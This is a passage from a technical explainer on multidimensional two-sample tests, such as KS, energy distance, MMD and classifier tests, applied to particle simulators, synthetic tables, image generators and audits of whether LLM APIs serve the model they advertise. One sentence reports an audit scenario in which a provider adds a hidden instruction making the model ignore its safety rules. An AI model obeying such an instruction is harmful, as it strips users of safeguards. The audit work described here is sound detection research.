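This looks like a good result, because even with a single variable, two independent samples of 100 from the same distribution typically have a KS statistic of about 0.12. But if each predicted photon had the same starting conditions as a true one, the two samples shared much of their variation, and a perfect network would have scored lower. The distance between two Geant4 runs with those starting conditions would show how low a perfect network could score.

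The network failed on photons with any number of reflections. The predicted and true patterns looked so different that Haide did not measure the distance between them.

Hagen, Haide and colleagues presented a more informative comparison on a poster in December 2021. For photons with one fixed starting position and direction, the ddKS was above 0.7 between a fast surrogate and Geant4 but below 0.05 between repeated Geant4 runs, so the surrogate was badly wrong for those photons. It's unclear which surrogate this was, because the poster's abstract mentions a neural network, but the panel with these results describes a fast analytical calculation, still in development, that took 79 nanoseconds per photon instead of 142 microseconds.

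The poster also suggests training models to minimise ddKS. Haide had already tried this on a simpler cone of light, using a smoothed version of the statistic, and the network's outputs collapsed to a single point in the middle of the cone. Networks trained with two other objectives reproduced the cone well. Haide's explanation for the collapse was that a small step towards the right distribution may leave ddKS unchanged, so training has no gradient to follow.

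### Column-by-column scores for synthetic tables

Organisations sometimes generate synthetic tables so that they can share data without releasing real records. Software for checking such tables often starts with one column at a time. SDMetrics, an open-source Python library, scores each numerical column as 1 − D, where D is the KS statistic, so a perfect match scores 1. For each pair of numerical columns it compares the correlation coefficients:

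pair score = 1 − |r_real − r_synthetic|/2

If a pair includes a categorical column, the library groups any numerical values into bins, then compares how often each combination of values occurs. The overall quality score is the average of the mean column score and the mean pair score.

The table below applies these formulas to three models whose marginals match the reference exactly. In the first, the reference variables are normal with a correlation of 0.7, but the model makes them independent. The second is the earlier V-shaped example, with x uniform between −1 and 1, and the model again makes the variables independent. The third is the earlier cube in which the model leaves alternate octants empty.

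| Fault | Column score | Pair score | Largest orthant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.7 lost | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.123 |
| V-shaped dependence lost | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.125 |
| Alternate octants empty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.125 |

The Peacock statistic is about the same for all three faults, but two of them get a perfect score. The pairwise check misses the V because the V has zero correlation. About 400 rows per sample would lower the threshold to 0.125 by Peacock's formula.

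Averaging can hide even the faults that the pair scores detect. A table with 20 columns has 190 pairs, so if one pair loses a correlation of 0.7 and every other score is perfect, the mean pair score falls by 0.002 and the overall score by 0.001. The individual pair scores are therefore more useful than the average.

The scores also lack a significance threshold. A column score of 0.95 means D = 0.05. With 1,000 rows in each table, this difference could be due to chance, because the 5% threshold is 0.061, but with 10,000 rows it is clear evidence that the distributions differ. A tester who knows which columns matter together, such as age, income and debt, can run a multidimensional test on that group alongside the column and pair scores. Testing every group of three is less practical, since 20 columns form 1,140 such groups.

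### Why text and images need another step

Language models produce text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number, but the numbers are arbitrary, so tokens have no natural order. Pixel brightness values are ordered, but even a small image has hundreds of pixels, and shifting the image slightly can change most of their values without changing what the image shows.

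Testers first convert each output to a short list of numbers, called features. For text, these might be the length of a response and a measure of how predictable it is. For images, they are usually values from inside a neural network trained on other images. The tester can then use any two-sample test to compare the features of the model's outputs with those of the reference, including a multidimensional KS test if there are only a few features.

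A test cannot distinguish two models whose outputs have the same joint distribution of the chosen features, however many outputs it compares. For example, if the only features are the numbers of words and sentences, a model that shuffled the words within every sentence would pass.

The method used to compare features can lose further information. Diefenbacher and colleagues describe the Fréchet Inception Distance, which takes features from an image-recognition network, approximates the model's and the reference's features with a normal distribution each, and calculates the distance between the two distributions. A normal distribution depends only on its means and covariances, so the distance ignores all other differences. If three features evenly filled a cube in the reference but only alternate octants of it in the model, the distance would be zero. The distance also has no p-value. The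 Kernel Inception Distance uses similar features but compares them with maximum mean discrepancy, which doesn't assume a normal distribution and allows a formal test.

### Which model is an API serving?

Many companies sell access to language models through an API, an interface that lets a program send a prompt and get text back. The customer can't see which model wrote the text. A provider could save money by using a cheaper model, or a quantised version of the same model, which stores its numbers less precisely.

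Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample problem. For a set of prompts, they collected responses from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, and compared the two samples using maximum mean discrepancy. To measure the similarity between two responses to the same prompt, they preferred the Hamming kernel, which is the number of positions at which the responses have the same token. This statistic is the average similarity within one sample, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between them.

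For a single prompt, this statistic equals the sum of the squared differences between the two models' token frequencies at each position. The test is therefore another column-by-column comparison, with each position in the text as a column. If one model writes "red car" half the time and "blue bus" the other half, and another does the same with "red bus" and "blue car", their word frequencies match at both positions, so the test can't distinguish them. Gao and colleagues prove this limitation.

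They chose it because it worked well with little data. With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses per prompt, its median power was 77.4% against quantised models and models with watermarks, which are statistical patterns added to make text traceable. A kernel that counts only identical responses can in principle detect any difference, but small samples may contain no two identical responses. The chosen test's power depended heavily on the model. It detected a 4-bit version of Llama-3 8B 93% of the time, but a 4-bit version of Gemma-2 9B only 12% of the time.

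Gao and colleagues then tested 31 API endpoints offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Providers could reasonably use either of two levels of numerical precision, so the researchers flagged an endpoint only if it differed from the published model at both levels. They flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

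### Reducing each response to one score

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave each response a single score. At each position, they ranked all possible tokens from most to least probable under the trusted model and took the logarithm of the chosen token's rank. The score is the average of these logarithms, so a response full of unexpected tokens scores high. For each prompt, they ranked the API's one response by score among 100 responses from the trusted model. If the API's model is the same as the trusted model, these ranks are uniformly distributed, and they tested this with a Cramér–von Mises test.

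They also ran an ordinary two-sample KS test on the same scores, pooled over 100 prompts. The table gives their results for 4-bit models. Each number is the power averaged over shares of substituted responses from 0% to 100%.

| Model | Rank test | Hamming test | KS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

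The KS test did much better when the provider had added a hidden instruction that made the model ignore its safety rules. Its average power was then 0.85 to 0.87, higher than the Hamming test's in all six cases and just below the rank test's.

Part of the KS test's weakness is probably poor calibration. When Zhu and colleagues compared each model with itself running on a different graphics processor, the KS test rejected in at most 0.4% of trials instead of the expected 5% or so. The standard threshold assumes that each sample has its own random mix of easy and hard prompts. Here both samples used the same prompts, so they differed less by chance than the threshold allows for. Setting the threshold by shuffling the sample labels within each prompt would correct this. However, pooling across prompts would still mix differences between prompts with differences between models, a problem the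 rank test avoids.

Features can also make a trivial difference look serious. For one provider's Mistral model, the Hamming test rejected in every trial, while the rank test rejected in only 19%. The provider had dropped the space at the start of each response, which shifted every later character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the Hamming test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

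### When there is no single correct reference

Honest providers use different settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore tests whether an endpoint matches any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The threshold has to be high enough for all of them, which reduces the test's power. When 10% of 200 requests went to a cheaper model, adapted versions of the rank test and the Hamming test never detected the substitution.

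A KS test on any single score would also have low power here. Replacing 10% of the responses can't change the CDF of a score by more than 0.10. With 200 responses and a very large reference sample, the 5% threshold is 0.096, even for a single configuration. The cheaper model's scores would have to be almost completely separate from the original model's for the change in the CDF to reach that threshold.

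*API-TAIL* instead counts individual responses that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability. For each response the method calculates

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

where s is the surprisal of each token, and H and σ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal that the claimed model would have at that position. For genuine responses, z is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The method chooses the temperature that brings the sum of the z values closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of a provider's settings. It then counts the responses with z above 3 and compares the count with a threshold from the legitimate configurations.

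The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. The power was zero even with 400 requests in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by the developer with default settings.

### Interpreting the result

*API-TAIL* and the earlier methods can reveal that an API has substituted a different model, but none can prove that it serves the model it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the Hamming test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. The test flags GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 from one service on both mathematics and science questions. The paper warns against treating a pass as proof that a model is genuine, because the test covers only the responses compared.

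With any two-sample test, failing to reject doesn't show that the model matches the reference. Suppose a KS test on one variable, with 1,000 points per sample, gives D = 0.04, which is below the rejection threshold of 0.061. Applying the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound to each sample shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true gap between the distribution functions is below 0.134. A tester who wants evidence that a model is good enough should state the largest acceptable gap in advance and collect enough data to show that the true gap is smaller.

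Even small errors are detectable in large samples. Cappelli and colleagues showed this with FlowSim, a model that generates sprays of particles called jets, each described by 16 variables. They compared FlowSim samples of different sizes with a million jets from the original simulation. The Z-score expresses a p-value as a number of standard deviations, so 1.64 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

| FlowSim jets tested | Median Z-score |
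|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 |
| 20,000 | 1.62 |
| 50,000 | 3.82 |
| 100,000 | 7.08 |
| 200,000 | 11.82 |

The model was the same in every row. Cappelli and colleagues suggest using such results to limit the number of events a model generates. By their test, FlowSim's errors stay below one standard deviation for samples of up to about 10,000 jets, so they may be harmless in a study of that size but not in one with 200,000. Diefenbacher and colleagues likewise recommend measuring how large the remaining differences are and where they occur.

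All of these p-values are valid only if the outputs are independent. They may not be if an API stores responses and sends the same one again. Gao and colleagues note that one provider disclosed semantic caching, which reuses a stored response when a new request is similar to an old one. Suppose a model matches the reference distribution exactly, but its 1,000 outputs consist of 500 independent outputs, each returned twice. A KS test against 1,000 independent reference points, at a nominal 5% level, would then reject about 17% of the time. With 100 independent outputs, each returned ten times, it would reject about 89% of the time.

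A permutation test that shuffles individual outputs has the same problem. It treats the copies as separate evidence and scatters them across both samples, but in the real data they are all in the same sample. Sending each prompt only once, as Zhu and colleagues do, reduces the risk. When outputs come in natural groups, such as the photons from one particle, the tester can shuffle whole groups if both samples have the same kind of groups.

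The tester should keep duplicates that come from independent draws. A model that has lost variety during training may produce the same output many times, and those repeats are a real difference from the reference.

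## How other multidimensional tests compare

Other multidimensional tests run the KS test along many directions, compare the distances between points, or train a program to tell the two samples apart, rather than count points in orthants. Researchers compared many of these alternatives between 2024 and 2026, but none of the benchmarks described in detail below includes an orthant test, so they give only indirect evidence about the tests of Peacock, Fasano and Franceschini, and their successors.

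### Averages of one-dimensional tests

The simplest alternative computes the KS statistic of each variable and takes the average. If Dᵢ is the largest gap for variable i, the statistic for d variables is

average KS = (1/d) · Σ √(nm/(n+m)) · Dᵢ

Averaging the one-dimensional KS statistics over all d coordinates takes about d·N·log N steps for N points in total, and changing the units doesn't affect the result. But the average misses every difference that leaves the marginal distributions unchanged.

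Grossi and colleagues introduced the sliced KS test to make the comparison sensitive to dependence between variables. It draws K random directions, projects both samples onto each one, and averages the K scaled KS statistics. This takes about K·N·(d + log N) steps. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, an average over all directions is zero only if the distributions are the same. The result depends on the variables' units because each projection adds the variables together.

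Averaging over directions can greatly reduce the measured difference. For the two normal distributions with correlations of +0.8 and −0.8, the gap between the CDFs is 0.24 along the direction where it is largest and averages about 0.14 over all directions. Adding 18 independent normal variables with the same distribution in both samples reduces the average to about 0.012, because a random direction gives little weight to the two variables whose correlation differs. The gap measured by the Peacock statistic would still be 0.295, but no program could search all its dividing points in 20 dimensions.

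The sliced Wasserstein distance also averages over random directions, but it uses the area between the two CDFs instead of the largest gap. For samples of equal size, the area for each direction is the average absolute difference between projected points of the same rank.

### The Radon–KS test

Instead of averaging over directions, the Radon–KS test looks for the worst one. Paik, Celentano, Green and Tibshirani proposed it in 2023. In its simplest form, the statistic is

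max over all w and b of |share of reference with w·x > b − share of model with w·x > b|

Each choice of w and b defines a flat boundary, and the test compares the share of each sample on one side of every possible boundary. More general versions replace this share with the average of (w·x − b)ᵏ over the points beyond the boundary, which gives more weight to points in the tails.

The simplest version of the Radon–KS test doesn't depend on the units of the data. Unlike the Peacock statistic, it also doesn't depend on rotation, because a flat boundary stays flat when rotated. However, the Peacock statistic is unaffected by nonlinear rescaling of the axes, such as taking logarithms, which can change the Radon–KS result by bending the test's flat boundaries.

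In principle, this test can detect any difference between two distributions, but finding the best boundary is hard. The number of ways a flat boundary can split N points grows roughly as N^d, so programs improve w and b step by step and may stop at a suboptimal boundary. A permutation test remains valid if it runs the same search after every shuffle, but a poor search reduces its power.

Harrison and colleagues proposed a different reduction to one dimension for cases where the reference has a known density f. They give each point x the score

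ζ(x) = probability, under the reference, of all locations where the density is at least f(x)

If the points come from the reference and its density has no flat regions, the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, which an ordinary KS test can check. The test is distribution-free in any number of dimensions, but it can't distinguish between locations with the same density. For two independent standard normal variables, the score is ζ = 1 − exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance from the centre. A model that reproduced the distribution of r but placed every point to the right of the centre would pass, although the Peacock statistic would show a gap of 0.5.

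### Distances between points

The energy distance compares the distances between the two samples with the distances within each. If X and X′ are independent draws from the reference, and Y and Y′ from the model, it is

D² = 2·E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

where E means the average. Suppose the reference is 0 or 2 with equal probability and the model always produces 1. The averages of the two distributions are the same, but the distance between an X and a Y is always 1, the average distance between two reference draws is also 1, and the distance between two model outputs is 0. D² is therefore 2 − 1 − 0 = 1.

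For distributions with finite means, the squared energy distance D² is zero only if the two distributions are the same. With a single variable, it equals twice the integral of the squared difference between the CDFs, so it includes differences across the whole range, while the KS statistic uses only the largest. The energy distance doesn't change under rotation, but it depends on the variables' units.

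Computing every distance takes about d·N² steps. A permutation test can store the distances and reuse them, so each shuffle takes about N² steps. In *PTED*, Connor Stone reduces the computation further by measuring distances only to a small set of points called landmarks. The test stays exact if it shuffles labels separately among the landmarks and among the other points. Reducing the number of landmarks from 8,192 to 512 made the program nearly ten times as fast, with almost no loss of power.

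Maximum mean discrepancy replaces distance with a measure of similarity, called a kernel:

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2·E k(X, Y)

Choosing k(x, y) = −‖x − y‖ gives the energy distance. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), is also common. It can in principle detect any difference, but its power depends on the width σ, which is often set to the median distance between points.

Some kernels can't detect every difference. Grossi and colleagues used (x·y/d + 1)⁴ because it has no width to choose, but a test with this kernel compares only averages of products of up to four coordinates. It would find a difference in the earlier cube where the model leaves alternate octants empty, because the average of xyz is 1/8 in the model and 0 in the reference. With the same construction in five dimensions, the averages first differ for the product of all five coordinates, so the test would miss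 the difference.

### Training a classifier

A trained test learns where the samples differ. The New Physics Learning Machine, which physicists developed to look for unexpected signals in collider data, fits a function f that estimates the logarithm of the model's density divided by the reference's. In the version that these benchmarks use, f is a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels centred on some of the data points zᵢ:

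f(x) = Σ wᵢ · exp(−‖x − zᵢ‖²/(2σ²))

Training chooses the weights wᵢ that best separate the reference points from the model's outputs. With n reference points and m outputs, the statistic is

t = 2·[Σ f(y) − (m/n)·Σ (exp(f(x)) − 1)]

The first sum runs over the outputs y, and the second over the reference points x. If f were exact, the second sum would average zero, and t would be about 2m times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference to the model. In practice, t is above zero even for a perfect model, because the program computes it on its training data. To find the threshold, the tester repeats the whole procedure, including training, on many pairs of reference samples.

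The user has to choose the kernel width σ, the number of kernel centres, and a penalty that keeps f smooth. In *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine*, Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025) chose these settings from reference data alone and showed that different settings make the test sensitive to different faults. The Gaussian kernels also make the test depend on the variables' units.

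The table compares the methods for N points in total.

| Test | What it misses | Depends on units? | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average KS | all differences in dependence alone | no | d·N·log N |
| Sliced KS | nothing in principle, but it dilutes differences in a few variables | yes | K·N·(d + log N) |
| Radon–KS, simplest version | nothing in principle, but the search may fail | no | up to N^d for an exact search |
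| Energy distance | nothing in principle, for finite averages | yes | d·N² |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | nothing in principle | yes | d·N² |
| MMD, fourth-power kernel | differences beyond products of four coordinates | yes | d·N² |
| New Physics Learning Machine | differences its kernels and settings can't represent | yes | repeated training |

### A benchmark with controlled distortions

Grossi and colleagues compared several of these tests in their 2024 study, published in *Machine Learning: Science and Technology* in 2025. They distorted a known reference distribution by an amount ε and searched for the smallest ε at which the average test statistic reached the 5% threshold. At that ε, a test detects the distortion roughly half the time.

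The references were normal distributions with correlated variables and mixtures of normal distributions, each with 5, 20 or 100 variables. Each sample had 10,000 to 100,000 points. The threshold came from 10,000 pairs of reference samples.

Six of the seven distortions change the marginal distributions by shifting the means, increasing the spreads, raising each value to a power slightly above or below 1, or adding normal or uniform noise. The seventh, the partial shuffling described earlier, changes only the dependence between variables.

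The table gives the smallest detectable shift of the means and the smallest detectable shuffled fraction for 20 variables and 50,000 points per sample. The last column gives the time needed to find the threshold for the mixture.

| Test | Mixture, shifted | Mixture, shuffled | Normal, shifted | Normal, shuffled | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average KS | 0.005 | not detected | 0.048 | not detected | 155 |
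| Sliced KS | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 509 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 338 |
| Fréchet Gaussian distance | 0.058 | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 2,795 |
| MMD, fourth-power kernel | 0.044 | 0.017 | 0.060 | 0.031 | 13,860 |

The Fréchet Gaussian distance applies the formula of the Fréchet Inception Distance directly to the variables. It compares covariances, so it is very good at detecting shuffling, which weakens the correlations between variables. It was the best test for this distortion at every number of variables tested.

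For distortions of the marginals, the average KS was about ten times as sensitive as the other tests on the mixtures, but had no such advantage on the normal distributions. Grossi and colleagues attribute this to the mixtures' multiple peaks. The width of the peaks probably matters too. Each peak's standard deviation was drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a mixture with five peaks in each of 20 variables has 100 peaks, so the smallest standard deviation is typically about 0.01. A shift of 0.005 moves that peak by half its standard deviation, which clearly changes the CDF of that variable. A random projection blurs the peak by combining that variable with the 19 others.

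The results support the conclusion of Grossi and colleagues that tests built from one-dimensional pieces can compete with tests that need more computation. But for the normal distributions, a test that knew both densities exactly could detect a shift of 0.006, about a ninth of the shift that any of the five tests needed. The benchmark's only distortion of the dependence between variables also changes their correlations, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well the tests detect V-shaped dependence or empty octants.

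### Particle jets and the effect of units

Grossi and colleagues repeated the experiment on about 177,000 simulated jets. One version describes each jet by its momentum, direction and mass, and the other by three measurements for each of 30 particles, 90 variables in total.

The three-variable data show how strongly units can affect a result. The next table gives the smallest detectable shuffled fraction with 50,000 jets per sample, before and after rescaling each variable to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

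| Test | Original units | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Gaussian distance | 0.221 | 0.006 |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 0.308 | 0.050 |
| Sliced KS | 0.296 | 0.062 |
| MMD, fourth-power kernel | 0.804 | 0.079 |

In the original units, momentum and mass have much larger values than direction, so they dominate the distances. Rescaling made the Fréchet Gaussian distance 35 times as sensitive. The average KS did not detect the shuffling with or without rescaling, and its results for the other distortions barely changed.

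With 90 variables, the average KS detected some distortions too small for the search to measure. Many of the weaker particles have momentum close to zero, so their distributions are narrow spikes, and even a tiny shift of a spike produces a large gap between the cumulative distributions. The Peacock statistic would also be sensitive to these shifts, because it can't be smaller than the KS statistic of any one variable. This sensitivity is useful if the position of the spike matters, but it could also lead to a simulator being rejected for an error with no practical effect.

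### Adding the classifier

In a 2025 comparison, Grossi and colleagues added the New Physics Learning Machine to the same benchmark. With 20 variables, it was the best test for shuffling. On the mixtures, it detected a shuffled fraction of 0.0015, compared with 0.0055 for the Fréchet Gaussian distance. On the normal distributions with 20,000 points, the fractions were 0.0027 and 0.0075. The New Physics Learning Machine also detected shifts of 0.0025 on the mixtures, about half the smallest shift that the average KS detected.

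The results for the 90-variable jets don't support Grossi and colleagues' description of the classifier as the best or second-best test in every scenario, within the uncertainties. On these jets, the classifier needed a shuffled fraction of 0.017, while the Fréchet Gaussian distance needed 0.004. When they raised values to a power slightly below 1, the classifier was the least sensitive of the six tests. Kernel methods often lose power as the number of variables grows, and Grossi and colleagues give this as the likely reason for the classifier's smaller advantage on such data.

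Its results for the three-variable jets are hard to believe. With 20,000 jets per sample, it reportedly detected shifts of at most 0.00005 standard deviations. Chance alone makes the averages of two such samples differ by about 0.01 standard deviations, 200 times as much. A sharp edge in the data could reveal smaller shifts, but kernels 4.2 standard deviations wide would blur it. The software may have treated the distorted and undistorted data differently in a way the classifier detected. The results for the normal distributions and mixtures are better evidence.

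The classifier is also slow. For the 20-variable mixture, one evaluation took 6.2 seconds, compared with 0.016 seconds for the average KS, and finding the threshold took 17 hours, compared with less than three minutes. Grossi and colleagues recommend the classifier for a final check and suggest faster tests for choosing between models during development.

Cappelli and colleagues used the classifier in this way on models called normalizing flows, which they trained on mixtures of normal distributions. For four variables, the median Z-score fell from 9.9 with 100,000 training points to 4.8 with 200,000 and 1.9 with 500,000. When they treated the model as the reference and tested the true data against it, the median score for 500,000 training points fell to 1.0. They attribute this to flows often putting some points where the true distribution has almost none. Such points stand out when the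 true distribution is the reference, but true data rarely look out of place within the model's broader distribution.

### Images and copied training data

In September 2026, Stone compared the energy test with five other methods, including the KS test. For data with many variables, he applied the KS test along the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most.

Stone took samples of 2,048 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and altered one sample by adding white noise, removing some of its zeros, or blending pairs of digits. The energy test and maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel gave nearly identical results and detected all three changes. The KS test missed even the strongest noise on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

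This failure occurred because the KS test used only the first principal component, the direction where the noise mattered least. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, adds 0.0625 to the variance in every direction. MNIST has a variance of about 5 along its first principal component, so the distribution there hardly changes. A test based on distances uses the total variance over all 784 pixels, to which the noise adds 49, nearly as much as the images' own total of about 53.

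The energy test was competitive in all of Stone's comparisons, but it can miss a difference in a few of many variables because normal variation in the rest can mask it. When Stone put a single extreme outlier into an otherwise correct sample of 100 points, none of the methods rejected the null hypothesis, however far away the outlier was.

In another experiment, Stone examined whether the tests could detect a model that copies its training data. The model picks one of 256 training points, drawn from two interlocking crescents, at random and adds normal noise. It blurs the crescents when there is a lot of noise and reproduces the training points when there is almost none.

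The energy test detected the copying, as did the Feature Likelihood Divergence, which fits a mixture of normal distributions to the samples. The KS test, the Fréchet distance and the usual one-sided version of maximum mean discrepancy did not. The energy test did so because Stone ran it in both directions, so it also rejects when the samples are more alike than chance allows. The estimate of D² averages zero for independent samples from the same distribution if it leaves out the zero distance from each point to itself. If the outputs are random copies of n training points, its expected value is −1/n times the average distance between those points. Detecting this requires comparing the outputs with the training data, since a held-out sample doesn't contain the copied points.

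Maximum mean discrepancy and orthant tests could both detect copying if they also rejected for unusually low values. For one continuous variable, copying at random makes the KS statistic smaller than usual by a factor of about √2. A test that rejects the lowest 5% of values would detect the copying about 35% of the time in large samples. More data wouldn't raise this rate, because the threshold shrinks as fast as the statistic.

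The energy test was worse at detecting the opposite fault. In the example with the most noise, the crescents were visibly blurred, but the energy test, the KS test, maximum mean discrepancy and the Fréchet distance all failed to detect a difference.

### Tests built from generative models

Some recent tests use the methods behind image generators to compare samples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests*, pair each reference point X with a model output Y and consider the straight line between them:

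Z_t = (1 − t)·X + t·Y

Here t runs from 0 to 1. If the two distributions are the same, swapping X and Y changes nothing on average, except that it reverses the direction of travel. The average movement at time t, seen at any one location, therefore cancels the movement at time 1 − t. A neural network h learns whatever movement is left over from half of the data. For each pair in the other half, the test computes the score

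½·[h(Z_t, t) + h(Z_{1−t}, t)] · (Y − X)

The scores average zero under the null hypothesis, and swapping X and Y reverses their signs. The p-value is therefore computed by flipping the signs at random, without retraining the network. The drawback is that only half of the data are left for the test.

Wang and colleagues tested images from four generators trained on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 generated and 1,000 real images each time. The table shows the power of the best version of their test and of MMD-FUSE, a test that combines many kernels, alongside each generator's clean FID, a standardised form of the Fréchet Inception Distance. A lower FID is supposed to mean better images.

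| Generator | Clean FID | Zero-Flow power | MMD-FUSE power |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | 6.29 | 36% | 18% |
| ScoreSDE | 6.48 | 32% | 17% |
| Rectified Flow | 7.38 | 40% | 27% |
| MeanFlow | 7.48 | 60% | 79% |

Power generally rose with the FID, except that all eight tests rejected images from StyleGAN-XL, which had the best (lowest) FID, more often than those from ScoreSDE. For the two tests in the table, the difference is smaller than the standard errors, but a test based on automated machine learning had rejection rates of 27% for StyleGAN-XL and 11% for ScoreSDE. The FID compares features, whereas the tests used the images themselves, so each can detect faults that the other misses, and their disagreement doesn't establish which generator is better.

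Two other papers compare paths in different ways. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (English, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gradually turns both samples into the same random noise and compares how well networks can undo the noise for each sample. It reports up to 33 percentage points more power than the strongest alternative on one synthetic and three image benchmarks. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) requires no training. It mixes every reference point with every model output and compares the result early on the path with its mirror image late on the path. Permutations give exact control of false positives, and the test matched or outperformed leading kernel tests.

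### Where an orthant test would rank

Puritz and colleagues made the closest direct comparison. They found that the Fasano–Franceschini test beat the Cramér test, a relative of the energy test, when the distributions differed only in the dependence between variables. Their study used small samples and few variables, so its results can't be combined with the benchmarks above into a single ranking.

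For a rough estimate of the shuffling distortion's effect, suppose the reference has two normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, and each sample has 50,000 points. If the model shuffles a small fraction ε of each column, a fraction of about 2ε of its rows lose their correlation. The largest quadrant gap is then about 0.295·ε, and Peacock's formula gives a 5% threshold of 0.0117.

| Method | Shuffled fraction it can detect |
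|---|---|
| Average KS | none |
| Peacock | about 0.04 |
| KS along the best direction, if known in advance | about 0.023 |
| Comparing the two correlation coefficients | about 0.003 |

So the Peacock test would detect what the average KS misses, but comparing the correlations would be more than ten times as sensitive. The Fréchet Gaussian distance probably does so well on shuffled data because it compares covariances.

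If the reference is the earlier V-shaped distribution instead, comparing correlations detects nothing, but the Peacock test would detect a shuffled fraction of about 0.05, almost the same as before.
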